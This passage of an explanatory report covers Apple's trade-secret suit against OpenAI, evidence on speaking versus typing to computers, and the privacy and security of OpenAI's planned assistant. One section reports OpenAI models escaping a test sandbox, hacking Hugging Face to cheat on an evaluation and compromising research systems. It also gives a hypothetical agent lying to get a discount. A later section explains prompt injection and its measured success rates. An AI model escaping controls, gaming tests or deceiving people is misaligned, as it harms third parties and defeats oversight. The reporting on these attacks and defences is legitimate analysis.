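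The allegations against Liu are the most detailed. He worked on the iPhone's electrical systems for eight years and left for OpenAI on 22 January 2026. According to Apple's *Complaint for Trade Secret Misappropriation and Breach of Contract* (2026), he failed to return a work laptop, and in February he discovered that a bug still let him into Apple's network storage. He wrote to Alyssa Peng, a friend still at Apple, that it was "so funny". Apple alleges that he then downloaded dozens of confidential files, including a compilation of more than a thousand pages and a presentation on how Apple makes and tests its main circuit boards. He also allegedly advised Peng on how to copy files without alerting the security team, and on which confidential material to study before her interview at OpenAI. Peng joined OpenAI in April.

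Tan spent 24 years at Apple and led product design for the iPhone and the Apple Watch. Apple alleges that he used OpenAI's job interviews to collect secrets. It says he asked candidates about an unannounced product by its internal code name, and told people who still worked at Apple to bring "actual parts", such as batteries and circuit boards, for "show and tell". One candidate, surprised that others had done this, said he hadn't known they could take parts from the office. Apple also accuses Tan of giving new recruits an internal document about Apple's security checks on departing staff.

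Two further allegations concern suppliers. They are the most relevant to the device because the speaker reportedly has a metal shell and a rechargeable battery. Apple alleges that OpenAI and io had one of Apple's partners carry out a secret metal-finishing process for them, after misleading the partner into thinking Apple had given permission. It also alleges that OpenAI used inside knowledge to question another supplier, which works with Apple on batteries and other things.

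Apple has much better evidence that people took information than that OpenAI built anything with it. It found the messages and download records on its own laptops and servers, and it concedes that it has "virtually no visibility" into OpenAI. The main exception is the metal-finishing claim, in which Apple alleges that OpenAI obtained finished pieces. If true, that is a more serious problem for the hardware than an engineer's downloads, which may never have influenced a design.

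### How OpenAI answered

OpenAI replied on 3 August in *Apple is getting this wrong* (2026). It said that it neither had nor wanted Apple's trade secrets, and that Tan had always told his team not to use other companies' confidential information. It also released messages and emails to support its account.

The messages help Liu to some extent, because they show Apple employees asking for his help after he had left. On 27 January a former colleague asked him what the team had decided about a component, and on 5 March someone asked whom to contact about part of a power system. Liu told them which folder to look in. Another person on that thread called the exchange "highly irregular" and asked to be removed from it. OpenAI argues that Apple often fails to cut off former employees' access, and that some of them still have files they don't want.

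This makes it more plausible that Liu had some Apple material for innocent reasons. But it does not explain the downloads Apple describes, because no one in the published messages asks him to copy files from Apple's network for himself. It also does not explain why he would have found his access so funny if he did not know about it.

The emails concern a smaller point, Apple's complaint that it wrote to OpenAI in February and never got a response. OpenAI showed that Apple's outside lawyer, Gabriel Gross, had thanked OpenAI's general counsel, Che Chang, for a telephone call that never took place. Gross had meant to write to a former Apple employee named Wang. The mistake understandably made Chang wonder whether Gross really represented Apple.

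But OpenAI overstates what the emails prove. Minutes earlier, Gross had also emailed Chang under a subject line about former Apple employees at OpenAI keeping confidential information, and asked when he was free to discuss it. Apple's in-house lawyers later confirmed that Gross's firm represented Apple and referred Chang back to it. The published correspondence ends there. OpenAI also writes that Apple said it was "resolving any issues", but in the email that phrase describes Wang's offer to cooperate with Apple and doesn't mean that the whole matter was nearly settled. OpenAI's claim that Apple never raised the specific allegations against Tan and Liu before suing is better supported.

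On 6 August OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case. On such a motion, a judge generally assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether the alleged conduct would break the law. A successful motion can therefore end all or part of a case before anyone has established what happened. OpenAI argues more broadly that Apple wants to stop its employees from leaving and has recast "ordinary job interviews" as theft, according to *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker* (2026), a Bloomberg story republished by Claims Journal.

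### From the injunction request to the October hearing

Apple asked for a preliminary injunction on 3 August, the day OpenAI published its reply. Claims Journal's *Apple Seeks Preliminary Injunction Against OpenAI in Trade Secrets Case* (2026) describes a request to stop OpenAI, Tan and Liu from accessing, acquiring, using or disclosing Apple's information. Daily Journal's *Apple seeks injunction in trade secrets suit against OpenAI* (2026) also mentions soliciting that information, which would cover the job interviews.

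To get such an order, Apple must show that it is likely to win and would otherwise suffer harm that money could not repair. The judge also weighs the public interest and the harm an injunction would do to OpenAI.

Apple needed more evidence from inside OpenAI, and on 13 October Judge Edward Davila ordered the company to hand some of it over quickly. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Ordered to Respond to Expedited Discovery in Apple Trade Secrets Suit* (2026) gives the details. The defendants had 14 days to produce three kinds of material, or five days for anything they had already collected:

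- copies of devices that their own forensic experts had already made for the case
- guides, scripts and presentations from OpenAI's interviews with Apple employees for hardware jobs
- all of Liu's conversations with Peng since 1 January on the messaging app LINE

Davila also allowed Apple to question Tan, Liu and Peng under oath within 30 days of receiving all the material. If everyone kept to the original schedule, Apple could have finished by 26 November.

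Davila gave Apple only part of what it wanted. He refused its request for all of OpenAI's research on metal finishes, power management and batteries, leaving that material for the ordinary exchange of evidence later in the case. He postponed decisions on requests for "Apple Originated Information" because the term was too vague. He also thought OpenAI's complaint that Apple wanted to rummage through a competitor's files was "not entirely frivolous".

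The risk of losing evidence helped Apple. Apple's expert concluded that Liu had used a file containing trade secrets in March 2026, and that in June he had told Peng to have Apple-issued devices "restored", which can erase their data. OpenAI's expert found no sign that Liu had used such a file with an AI platform. Both could be right, since an engineer can open a file without giving it to a chatbot. Davila did not decide between the experts, but he called Apple's worry about losing logs and similar data "well-taken", a phrase that Law360's *Apple Gets Expedited OpenAI Discovery In Trade Secret Case* also quoted.

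At the injunction hearing the next day, Davila said he was "highly likely" to bar former Apple employees at OpenAI from using Apple's proprietary information, Claims Journal reports. He was less receptive to Apple's proposal for a forensic inspection of every device and file store containing its secrets, which he called a "huge ask". Apple's lawyer answered that OpenAI had only a few "bad apples", not 400, and that Apple would limit the inspections to a small number of people.

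OpenAI then offered much of what Apple wanted. *OpenAI agrees not to use alleged Apple trade secrets amid ongoing lawsuit* (Mendes, 2026) reports that the company voluntarily agreed at the hearing not to use the disputed secrets while the case continues. It also agreed to have forensic copies made of 14 employees' devices, according to Levytam (2026), in *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets [Report]*. Fourteen people are about 3% of the former Apple employees at OpenAI, which is consistent with Apple's suggestion that only a few of them acted wrongly.

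A promise barely restricts OpenAI if the company has none of the secrets, as it maintains. The promise could also spare OpenAI an injunction while it prepares to go public. But Thompson refused to accept a voluntary promise in the iyO case, and Davila could do the same. A company that breaks an injunction is in contempt of court and faces fines. OpenAI would face the same risk for breaking its promise to Davila only if he has written it into an order.

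On the day of the hearing, OpenAI told the court that a former employee who had returned to Apple had sent more than a hundred confidential files about at least one unreleased device to personal accounts, and had presented OpenAI's product plans to senior Apple executives. Apple said it had found no evidence of this and called the filing a distraction. Law360's *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Worker Took Confidential Files To Apple* reports that OpenAI asked for time to investigate and possibly file counterclaims. Counterclaims would probably lengthen the case, but they would not release OpenAI from its promise.

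The latest reported step came two weeks later, in an order for more details about OpenAI's recruitment and its employees' use of devices and tools. AppleInsider's *Judge grants yet more of Apple's requests for OpenAI information* (2026) described the order on 28 October. It may cover a narrower version of the requests Davila had postponed. Coverage up to early December reports no ruling on the injunction or the motion to dismiss, so it is unclear whether he has done what he called "highly likely".

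### Could an order about secrets hold up a product?

If a court barred OpenAI from using certain secrets, the company could still sell any device it could make without them. An injunction against selling a device would keep it off the shelves even if only one part had used the disputed information. Davila's remarks in October were about an injunction against using secrets.

To get the second kind, Apple would almost certainly have to show which secret went into which part of the device. The best evidence would be OpenAI's engineering records, and Davila declined to make OpenAI hand over those on metal finishes, power and batteries early. Apple can ask for them again in the normal course of the case, but the delay makes a ban on sales before March 2027 unlikely.

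An order about trade secrets could still cause a delay if OpenAI has been using one. For example, if the speaker's metal shell depends on the disputed finishing process, OpenAI would have to stop using that process, find another, order samples, and check that the new finish looked right and did not scratch or corrode. A different coating can also change a part's thickness slightly, so the pieces might no longer fit together. If this took four months from the October hearing, OpenAI would have a new shell in mid-February and only about two weeks to build stock before the earliest date it gave the court.

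The change would be more expensive because OpenAI had reportedly settled the design by late July. By that stage a company is usually ordering tools and reserving factory time, and changing how one part is made can delay the others.

Apple's claims might also delay OpenAI even if it never used the secrets. Apple has given the defendants a preliminary list of the secrets it claims, but a list cannot settle every case. An engineer who learned at Apple how to arrange a circuit board may not know whether using a similar arrangement at OpenAI is ordinary skill or a breach of the promise. A cautious team would ask a lawyer and wait, or give the work to someone who never worked at Apple. With more than 400 former Apple employees at OpenAI, either could slow the hardware team.

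Suppliers may become cautious too. Apple names Foxconn, Luxshare and Goertek as companies OpenAI has engaged for its hardware, and all three also work for Apple. A supplier that depends on iPhone orders has good reason to demand proof that a process belongs to OpenAI before starting work, or to turn the job down.

No court is known to have stopped work on the device. In an October court filing, OpenAI said it "is developing a new family of devices designed for the AI era", though the company would naturally describe its plans that way. Forlini and Herrera wrote in July that the suit had thrown OpenAI's plans "into chaos", which seems too strong for the evidence so far. A source inside the project would be better evidence of chaos than the existence of a lawsuit.

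Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, a court can in exceptional circumstances let a defendant keep using a secret in return for a reasonable royalty, instead of ordering the work to stop. OpenAI could also settle and pay Apple for a licence, though Apple has little reason to help a competitor launch on time.

If OpenAI's denials are true, the case should take up some of Tan's time and run up large legal fees, but the device could still go on sale in spring 2027. If the metal-finishing allegation is true and the process is used on the speaker, a delay of several months is plausible even without a ban on sales. The device could also be late for reasons unrelated to Apple, such as the privacy and computing power problems reported before the lawsuit.

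## Will people talk to computers instead of typing?

In late July 2026 Brockman twice predicted that people would mostly stop typing, and he was bolder at the briefing for reporters in New York than in his interview with Stern. At the briefing he called clicking and typing a "phase" and said that in a couple of years "no one's going to want to do it anymore", according to Forlini. He told Stern that people would talk to their computers for the "vast majority of what we do", as Bonifield quotes him. According to Video Highlight's automatic summary of the interview, he expects people to speak longer messages but perhaps still type quick ones.

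Brockman's main reason was that speech is "a far more natural way to interact with a machine", as The Next Web quotes him. He also thinks the machine should adapt to the person, and he told the reporters in New York that no one was clicking and typing a hundred years ago. No one was clicking in 1926, but typewriters were common in offices, and many people who have typed since childhood find it natural enough. Atty Eleti, the product lead for ChatGPT Voice, was more cautious, telling Axios only that voice could in time become "kind of the primary interface to computing".

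Naturalness is hard to measure, but researchers have measured speed and errors and recorded which method people pick when they are free to choose.

### How much faster is speaking?

In the laboratory study *Comparing Speech and Keyboard Text Entry for Short Messages in Two Languages*, Ruan, Wobbrock and colleagues (2016) asked 48 university students to copy 50 short phrases on an iPhone by speaking and 50 by typing on the touchscreen. The 24 English speakers entered 153 words a minute by speech and 52 by typing, including time spent on corrections. The 24 Mandarin speakers entered 123 and 43. The finished English text had a slightly higher error rate with speech (0.55%) than with typing (0.35%).

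These conditions favored speech, because the students sat in a quiet room, copied phrases instead of composing their own, and didn't need punctuation. They also typed on a phone, whereas Brockman was talking about computers, and most people type faster on a full-size keyboard. But even someone typing 100 words a minute, which few people can do, would take about 50% longer to enter the same text than the students took by speaking.

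People also produce words faster by voice when they have to compose what they say. In *AI Conversational Interviewing*, Wuttke, Lang and colleagues (2026) had an AI interview people in Germany about migration policy, and randomly assigned them to talk, type or choose between the two. People produced 52.5 words a minute when talking and 21.1 when typing, and about twice as many words overall when talking. The typed answers had longer and denser sentences, so the spoken answers may not have contained twice as much information. But typing seems to have tired people, because their typed answers got shorter after about ten exchanges.

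### Why listening takes longer than reading

A computer that people talk to usually talks back, and hearing a reply takes longer than reading it. Brysbaert and Vantieghem (2023), in *No Correlation Between Articulation Speed and Silent Reading Rate*, timed 94 Dutch-speaking adults reading short texts about as difficult as a newspaper. The participants averaged 252 words a minute reading silently and 160 reading aloud.

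Suppose someone sends an assistant a 300-word message and gets a 300-word reply. At the speeds Ruan and colleagues measured, the message takes about 1 minute 58 seconds to dictate and 5 minutes 45 seconds to type. If the assistant speaks at the pace of a person reading aloud, the reply takes about 1 minute 52 seconds to hear, compared with 1 minute 11 seconds to read.

| | Hear the reply | Read the reply |
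|---|---|---|
| Speak the message | 3 min 50 s | 3 min 9 s |
| Type the message | 7 min 37 s | 6 min 56 s |

Speaking the message instead of typing it saves nearly four minutes, while listening to the reply instead of reading it adds 41 seconds, so it is quickest to speak and then read. These figures are rough because they come from different people, languages and tasks.

The example also favors speech, because people often ask a short question and get a long answer. On the same figures, speaking saves about 0.76 seconds per word over typing, while listening adds about 0.14 seconds per word over reading. An all-voice conversation is therefore slower than a written one once the reply is more than about five and a half times as long as the request. A 20-word question with a 400-word answer would take about 2 minutes 38 seconds by voice and 1 minute 58 seconds in writing.

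An assistant could talk faster. Brysbaert and Vantieghem cite earlier research in which people still understood speech fairly well at 270 words a minute, slightly above the average reading speed. But a reader can skip to the paragraph that matters or compare two prices side by side, and both are awkward by ear at any speed.

The assistant could also say less. *Not the Same Protector* (2026) compared the length of chatbots' spoken and written replies, with 30 replies in each condition. The median reply from Google's Gemini was 44 words by voice and 404 in text. The medians for Anthropic's Claude were 76 and 217, while those for OpenAI's GPT were nearly the same, at 113 and 118. A 44-word answer takes only about 16 seconds to hear, but it has to leave out most of what a 404-word answer contains. The shorter answer is better for a weather report, but someone comparing three insurance policies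 would probably have to ask for the rest.

### Thinking, editing and pointing

Speed matters less when the slow part is deciding what to say. In *Say What?*, Riegel, Pădurean and colleagues (2026) studied 919 students on an introductory programming course in Auckland, who had to describe small programs in plain English so that an AI could write the code. They could type or speak. One student who preferred typing said, "I am not bottlenecked by my typing speed, but rather, my thought speed". When speaking, the student had to plan the whole request beforehand or fix it afterwards. Others found that talking helped them get a rough idea out, and one liked to start by speaking and then tidy up by typing.

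On two of the three problems, students who typed were more likely to get working code on the first attempt than students who sent a spoken request unedited (52% against 35%, and 58% against 38%). The third problem showed no clear difference. Students who corrected the transcript before sending it did not clearly differ from those who typed, but at most 35 students did this on any problem, so the study could easily have missed a difference. Students also chose their own method, so those who chose speech may already have differed from those who typed.

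Hu, Segura and colleagues (2026), in *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?*, removed that problem by giving five small open models the same questions in two forms. They rewrote questions from six standard tests to resemble either transcribed speech or careless typing. On maths and programming, the models scored 6 to 7 percentage points lower on the speech-like versions than on the mistyped ones. On multiple-choice questions, they scored about the same on both.

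Deleting the "um"s did not help. The models handled added words well but did badly when original words were missing. The worst version by far imitated a dictation tool that condenses what the speaker said, and it lowered the score on one maths test by 26 points. GPT-6 Astra is far stronger than any of these models and probably handles rambling speech better, and GPT-Live processes the audio directly instead of a transcript. But if a tool drops a condition from a request, even an excellent model cannot recover it.

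Speech looks weakest for editing. Every comment the Auckland students made about revising a spoken prompt was negative. In the iPhone experiment, people who had dictated a phrase spent 86% of their correction time using the keyboard, even though they could have spoken the correction. Forlini doubts that voice alone would work for in-depth editing or code reviews, and this evidence supports her. To move a clause in a contract by voice, the user has to say which clause to move and where to put it, instead of just dragging it.

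The same applies to much of what people do with a mouse. *The State of Speech in HCI* (2018), a review of speech in human-computer interaction, found that experiments comparing speech with keyboard and mouse had mixed results. In a 1995 experiment, people annotating a document made more errors by speech and preferred the mouse. Speech recognition was poor then, which probably explains many of the errors, but pointing at a sentence is still quicker than describing where it is.

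### Offices, secrets and accents

Many people who work at computers share a room. The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures has fitted four desks with microphones for dictation, and some of its investors believe they work faster that way. But the firm told Forlini that they sometimes "feel a bit awkward" in its open-plan office. If everyone in a shared room dictated, they would also have to concentrate while others talked.

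Stern raised this problem in her interview, and Brockman brought up the soundproof "beak" masks. He doesn't wear one, but he said they show "where there's product market fit", meaning that people want the product enough to buy it. Bonifield adds that everyone seems to agree the masks are not a good solution. The masks show that a few people like dictation enough to look odd at work, but they are equally good evidence that talking to a computer in an office bothers people.

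Confidential work is harder to do by voice. A lawyer on a train can type an email about a client's divorce but can't dictate it without risking being overheard. People may also be more reserved when they speak. In a randomised study of chatbot use, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), participants disclosed more about themselves in text than by voice. The study does not show that they feared being overheard, but an assistant that handles somebody's health or money needs information that people may prefer to type.

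Seventeen of the Auckland students said they preferred typing because English was not their first language, and fifteen of them worried the software would misunderstand their accent. Riegel and colleagues transcribed speech with Whisper, a model OpenAI released in 2022, so newer software may do better. OpenAI says GPT-Live is better at ignoring traffic and nearby conversations, and its ability to handle pauses should help people who stutter. But OpenAI's launch announcement gives no results for people with speech impairments, and an average score could easily hide a group whose speech the model rarely recognizes.

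Speech may be the only practical way to work for someone who cannot use their hands, but someone who cannot speak needs a keyboard or a substitute for one to use a computer. Accessibility is therefore a good reason to add voice everywhere, but not to remove other input methods.

### Can better products remove these limits?

Whispering is the most direct answer to the office problem. Wispr Flow, the dictation software that Menlo uses, can pick up a low voice, which the company says is necessary when a colleague sits a foot away. Forlini finds the idea "borderline creepy", though people got used to colleagues who seemed to be talking to themselves while using wireless earphones. Whispering would do much more to reduce office noise than to keep information from the person at the next desk.

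Screens largely solve the problem of slow spoken replies. In ChatGPT Voice, users can follow the answer as text while they listen, and type when they cannot speak, according to OpenAI's help page. The app also shows cards for things like weather and share prices. Users can therefore speak and then read, which was the fastest combination in the worked example, but they may not like it best. Riegel and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Korkmaz and colleagues in which participants tried all four combinations of spoken and written input and output. Speaking and then reading could be very efficient, but participants preferred written input and output because it gave them more control. A speaker without a screen, like the one OpenAI is reportedly making, could offer the fastest combination only by sending its answers to a phone or computer.

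The most ambitious answer is that people will give computers far fewer instructions. The Star reported that Altman predicted in December 2025 that "dumb, reactive" computers would become "proactive" and understand what their users intend. Brockman expects the interface to disappear into an agent that keeps working on the user's behalf, according to the description of his interview with Kantrowitz from the start of July 2026. Dots already do some of this.

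If that happens, clicking should decline much more than typing. One sentence to an agent can replace forty clicks on an airline's website, and the user can type that sentence almost as easily as say it. At the speeds in the iPhone experiment, a 15-word instruction takes about 6 seconds to speak and 17 to type. Saving 11 seconds makes little difference on a job that takes the agent ten minutes, and it hardly justifies disturbing a colleague. Users would also give fewer instructions, so they would have fewer occasions to speak. Voice would still be better when the user is cooking or driving, or has a lot of background to explain.

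### How many people talk to ChatGPT now?

According to OpenAI's July count, more than 150 million people talk to ChatGPT each week, which is roughly 15% of its billion or so users. The billion may not be a weekly count, and if it isn't, the weekly share would be somewhat higher.

But the 15% figure measures people rather than use, so someone who dictates one question a week counts as much as someone who talks to ChatGPT all day. If all users sent the same number of requests, and the 150 million spoke half of theirs, voice would account for about 7.5% of requests. If they spoke one in ten, it would be 1.5%. OpenAI has not published the actual share of requests made by voice. Its figure also combines conversations with dictation, where the user speaks but gets a written answer.

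The examples OpenAI gives with the figure are hands-free help, language practice, bedtime stories and chatting on a commute, few of which replace typing at a desk. The count also predates ChatGPT Voice in the desktop app, where Brockman's prediction will succeed or fail. Dictation at work is growing. According to Forlini, 450 of the Fortune 500 companies use Wispr Flow, although a company could presumably be counted with only a handful of users.

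When people at a computer can choose, most still type. In the Auckland study, 88.5% of the students only typed, 4.8% only spoke and 6.7% tried both, though some had no microphone and the tasks were short. In the German study, participants who could choose overwhelmingly picked the typed interview, and dropouts were concentrated among those told to speak. Only 55.6% of people in the voice interviews reported no trouble answering, compared with 79.4% in the typed ones. Those who had chosen voice, however, liked the interview very much.

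GPT-Live handles conversation better than the software in either study, so these shares will probably rise. Speech could well become the usual way to give long instructions in private within the couple of years Brockman allowed, but two years looks much too short for it to become the norm for the vast majority of work in a shared office.

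## What would people have to trust such an assistant with?

People would have to let an assistant like the one Brockman described hear them, read their messages and act through their accounts. Stern spent much of the last third of her interview on trust. Her questions about the Hugging Face incident, the backlash against AI and ChatGPT's incognito mode took up more than six minutes, about four times as long as her questions about devices.

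According to Video Highlight's software-written summary, Brockman acknowledged that distrust of AI was growing and stressed that OpenAI had to be transparent to regain public confidence. He called the Hugging Face incident a wake-up call and said OpenAI was investing in verifiable systems for managing users' data. "Wake-up call" and "verifiable" may be the software's words rather than his.

A month earlier, he had argued that OpenAI would build trust through user control and oversight, according to a summary of his appearance in Kantrowitz's *Big Technology AI Summit (full)* (2026). User control lets people check what the assistant is doing, while verifiable systems would let them check what OpenAI is doing with their data.

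### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to get data that would help them cheat on the test. The test measured how good the models were at hacking, and OpenAI had reduced their safeguards for it, but nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. OpenAI later wrote in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that the models had got around the controls meant to isolate them and had also compromised part of its research systems.

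Brockman mostly treated the incident as a sign of how capable the models had become. In a 23 July interview, *What it's like to be a founder of the most high-stakes startup* (Shontell, 2026), he said it stood out to him that Hugging Face had been unable to use OpenAI's model to defend itself. According to Forlini, Hugging Face had tried an American model, found that its guardrails made it useless for the job, and turned to a Chinese one. Guardrails that block defensive work are a problem for defenders, but they do not explain why OpenAI's models did not stay within their limits.

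He came closer to answering this question when he told Shontell how OpenAI monitors its models. A model writes out its reasoning before acting, and OpenAI can check that reasoning for signs of trouble. Brockman said OpenAI refuses to train models to make their reasoning look good, because it would then no longer reliably show what the model is doing. The policy is sensible, but ChatGPT's users have to take OpenAI's word that the company follows it.

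The incident is evidence that an agent can pursue a goal by means its owner would never have approved, and that OpenAI can overestimate its own barriers. In a household, an agent told to find the cheapest fare might falsely claim a death in the family to get a discount. The incident is much weaker evidence that a home assistant would hack anyone, because customers get models with their safeguards on and few will set them a hacking test.

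### What could "verifiable" mean?

When someone uses an ordinary chatbot, the company's servers decrypt the conversation so that the model can process it. The company may promise not to read or keep the conversation, but the user cannot check whether it does.

Engineers have a partial solution, which Sun and Guzzo (2026), in *Private AI*, outline for TikTok. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a sealed area inside a server's processor, and on remote attestation, a way for the chip to prove what is running there. In a typical design:

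1. The processor isolates part of its memory so that the rest of the machine, and the staff who run it, cannot read it.
2. The chip computes a fingerprint of the software in the sealed area and signs it with a key built into the hardware.
3. The user's phone checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of software that outsiders have been able to inspect.
4. If both match, the phone sends the conversation, encrypted so that only the sealed area can open it.

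The third step matters most. Tinfoil (2025) has a commercial interest in private AI, but it is right to argue that ChatGPT's users would need a way to confirm that OpenAI had set up the hardware correctly and was running the right code. Otherwise OpenAI, under a court order, or a rogue employee could switch off the protection without anyone noticing.

Attestation proves which program is running, but not that the program is harmless. A program that stores every conversation would pass as long as it matched its published code. Attestation also protects data only inside the sealed area. Once an agent emails a dentist for its owner, the dentist's email provider has the message too.

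### What has OpenAI released?

OpenAI does not appear to have given ordinary ChatGPT users anything of this kind, but it has a team called Private Stack working on the problem. The team's leader, Tetali, argues in the conference talk *Improving Safety with Privacy* that encryption and attestation can give stronger guarantees than a company's policy alone. He also calls this an open area of exploration and lists unsolved difficulties, such as software updates and handling appeals.

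The closest thing to a product is Private Safety Processing, which OpenAI previewed on 19 August, three weeks after the Stern interview. It is for eligible businesses that use OpenAI's models through the API under "zero data retention", which means OpenAI does not keep their prompts or the answers. The system is supposed to detect misuse that only becomes visible across several requests, without showing the content to OpenAI's staff. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the content stays on infrastructure the customer controls. In a second version, still in development, OpenAI would store it under encryption keys that only the customer holds. Staff would see only the type and severity of an alert, except that OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material for manual review and reporting.

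This is a stronger offer than Anthropic's. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) notes that Anthropic requires businesses using its most advanced models to accept 30 days of data retention. But OpenAI did not explain how a customer could check that staff see only the alerts. It planned to start the rollout and publish a technical white paper in September, but the paper appears not to have come out by early December. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports that the offer does not cover consumer ChatGPT plans.

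In 2023 OpenAI let users turn off their chat history, which Nicholas Turley, a product executive, likened to a browser's incognito mode. OpenAI still kept the conversations for 30 days to monitor for abuse, as the Pakistani newspaper Daily Times reported. In May 2025 a federal court ordered OpenAI to keep even temporary and deleted chats, and that obligation ended in September. A court can therefore stop the company from keeping a promise to delete data.

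OpenAI was considering encryption for temporary chats in August 2025, according to Axios' *OpenAI weighs encryption for temporary chats* (2025). Meta released a private mode first, launching Incognito Chat for its AI on WhatsApp in May 2026. It runs in a trusted execution environment, and Meta says it cannot read the conversations. An analysis published by the Cross-Border Data Forum called it the most significant structural move in consumer chatbot privacy for two years. Since a mass-market version is possible, OpenAI can't reasonably argue that the technology isn't ready.

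Brockman's assistant would be much harder to build this way. MacRumors' *Meta AI App Gets 'Incognito Chat' as OpenAI Faces Lawsuits* (2026) reports that Meta's mode handles only text and forgets everything when the user leaves. A Jarvis-like assistant has to remember its owner for years and work while they sleep. Axios noted that some ChatGPT features, including long-term memory, depend on OpenAI having access to the data.

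### What people would get in return

According to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*, Altman introduced dots, OpenAI's always-on agents, in September as "an AI helper that always has your back", inspired by the films people grew up with. Brockman made a more physical case to Shontell, saying that computers leave people hunched over and with carpal tunnel syndrome.

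He also told her about a friend in hospital whose doctor was about to give her an antibiotic. The friend asked ChatGPT, which warned that the drug could be fatal given her medical history. The doctor, it turned out, had had only five minutes to read her chart. This is a single second-hand story from an executive of the company that sells the product, but it illustrates the trade-off well, because ChatGPT could give the warning only if it knew her medical history. OpenAI has since begun letting users in the United States connect their medical records.

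Disabled people may have the most to gain. Someone with a severe tremor can already dictate a letter, but still has to hit the small buttons on a pharmacy's website to order a prescription. An agent could press those buttons for them. Many people in this position now give their passwords to a relative or a paid carer, so they would be comparing the assistant with a person who can see everything in their accounts, and some would prefer the assistant.

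Older people who live alone might value the company as well as the help. Quiroz-Gutierrez writes that ElliQ, a talking companion for older adults, tracks appointments and measurements such as blood pressure. OpenAI's speaker could do the same and also reschedule appointments.

For most other owners, the main benefit would be time. An agent that spends half an hour on an insurance form saves its owner most of that half hour, unless checking the answers takes as long. Two months after the launch of dots, the evidence of time saved at home is still mostly reviewers' impressions and OpenAI's examples.

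### Guests and children in the room

The person who buys a speaker can read and accept its terms, but the microphone and reported camera would also pick up people who haven't, such as a babysitter or a visiting six-year-old.

An ordinary smart speaker limits this by listening for a wake word on the device and sending only what follows to a data centre. OpenAI's reported speaker is supposed to help before anyone asks, so it would have to analyse the room without waiting for a wake word. OpenAI has not said whether it would do this on the device or in a data centre, which would make a big difference to privacy. Face recognition adds a further difficulty, because the speaker has to scan a visitor's face to establish that the visitor is not a member of the family.

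Earlier voice assistants are the best guide to what can go wrong. In 2023 Amazon agreed to pay $25 million after the US government accused it of keeping children's Alexa recordings indefinitely and failing to honour parents' deletion requests. In January 2025 Apple, which denied wrongdoing, agreed to pay $95 million to settle claims that Siri had recorded people who never meant to activate it. The settlements don't establish what happened, but both disputes involved devices that were supposed to listen much less than OpenAI's would.

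ChatGPT already reads messages from people who never signed up for it. Since August 2026, a plugin for its Mac app has been able to search a user's text messages, including those sent by other people, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business* (2026). In October, OpenAI extended iCloud email and calendar access to every ChatGPT plan, according to its *Release notes* (2026).

The existing safeguards apply almost entirely to the account holder. In *Clear privacy choices, with protections built in*, OpenAI promises never to sell users' data or share their conversations with advertisers. Users can also opt out of having their data used to train OpenAI's models, and on personal plans the opt-out covers what a dot does and the data from connected apps. But Privacy International's *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy*, which examines OpenAI's claim that "you're always in control",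 warns that the data these tools collect could become a target for exploitation. OpenAI's claim also leaves out people other than the user, such as a babysitter.

Even the owner has less control over dots than over ordinary chats. Users cannot currently view or delete a dot's individual memories, according to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), a security site's guide from 3 December. If a friend asks the owner to make the dot forget her divorce, the owner has no direct way to do it. Turning off ChatGPT's memory stops ChatGPT and the dot from sharing memories but doesn't delete those the dot already has.

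In April OpenAI released a small model called Privacy Filter that finds and masks personal details in text. Developers can download it, so a manufacturer could in principle remove names from a transcript before sending it anywhere. It would be less useful for a smart speaker that sends audio, since many people can be recognised by their voices.

OpenAI has not announced the speaker or any privacy controls for it. A physical shutter and a switch that cuts power to the microphone would help more than another settings page, since a guest can see a shutter and ask the owner to close it.

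### An agent with the owner's accounts

An agent that can log in to accounts can do harm by mistake, for instance by changing the wrong flight, or because somebody else has given it instructions. A language model receives both its owner's request and the contents of a web page as text, and has to distinguish instructions from information. An attacker can therefore hide instructions in a page, document or email that the agent is likely to read. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

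Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI has conceded some of these attacks are likely to persist. OpenAI's January 2025 safety document for Operator, an early browsing agent, reported that the attack succeeded in 23% of 31 test scenarios, down from 62% without any defences. Anthropic tested its own browser agent that August with 123 cases, and its defences cut the attack success rate from 23.6% to 11.2%.

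Current models should do much better, since those tests are more than a year old and companies now train their models to resist such attacks. The two results also aren't comparable, because each company designed its own test. But even a very low success rate for attacks can be a problem, because attackers can try as many times as they like. If an agent resisted 999 attacks out of 1,000 and a malicious email reached a million such agents, about 1,000 of them would obey it.

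OpenAI has built several safeguards into dots, and customers can use them now. A dot can use a saved login only after its owner approves the sign-in, and if the login comes from the password manager 1Password, the model never receives the password. OpenAI also says a dot asks before making purchases and leaves the most sensitive actions, such as transferring money, to its owner. An activity page lists what the dot has done. According to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), owners can also set their own rules, and a separate check runs before a dot acts.

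Hiding the password prevents an attacker from stealing it through the model, but it does not stop a deceived agent from misusing the account. Xcelcor explains that after the owner approves a sign-in, the dot stays signed in until the session expires and can return without asking again. If it read a hidden instruction the next day, it would still have access to the account. Requiring approval for payments wouldn't necessarily help, because an attacker may want the contents of an inbox rather than money. OpenAI says its defences reduce the risk of an unwanted action but "do not eliminate it".

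People who want more protection can turn on Lockdown Mode. OpenAI introduced it for large organisations in February 2026 and began extending it to personal accounts on 4 June, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026). It blocks the routes by which a deceived model could send data out. However, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* that it disables live browsing and agent mode, so a user who turns it on gives up most of what would make ChatGPT resemble Jarvis.

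A more practical precaution is to give the agent less access. Xcelcor recommends starting with a site where a mistake would do little harm, leaving banking for later, and using the setting that makes a dot ask before it opens each new website.

### Attachment to a voice

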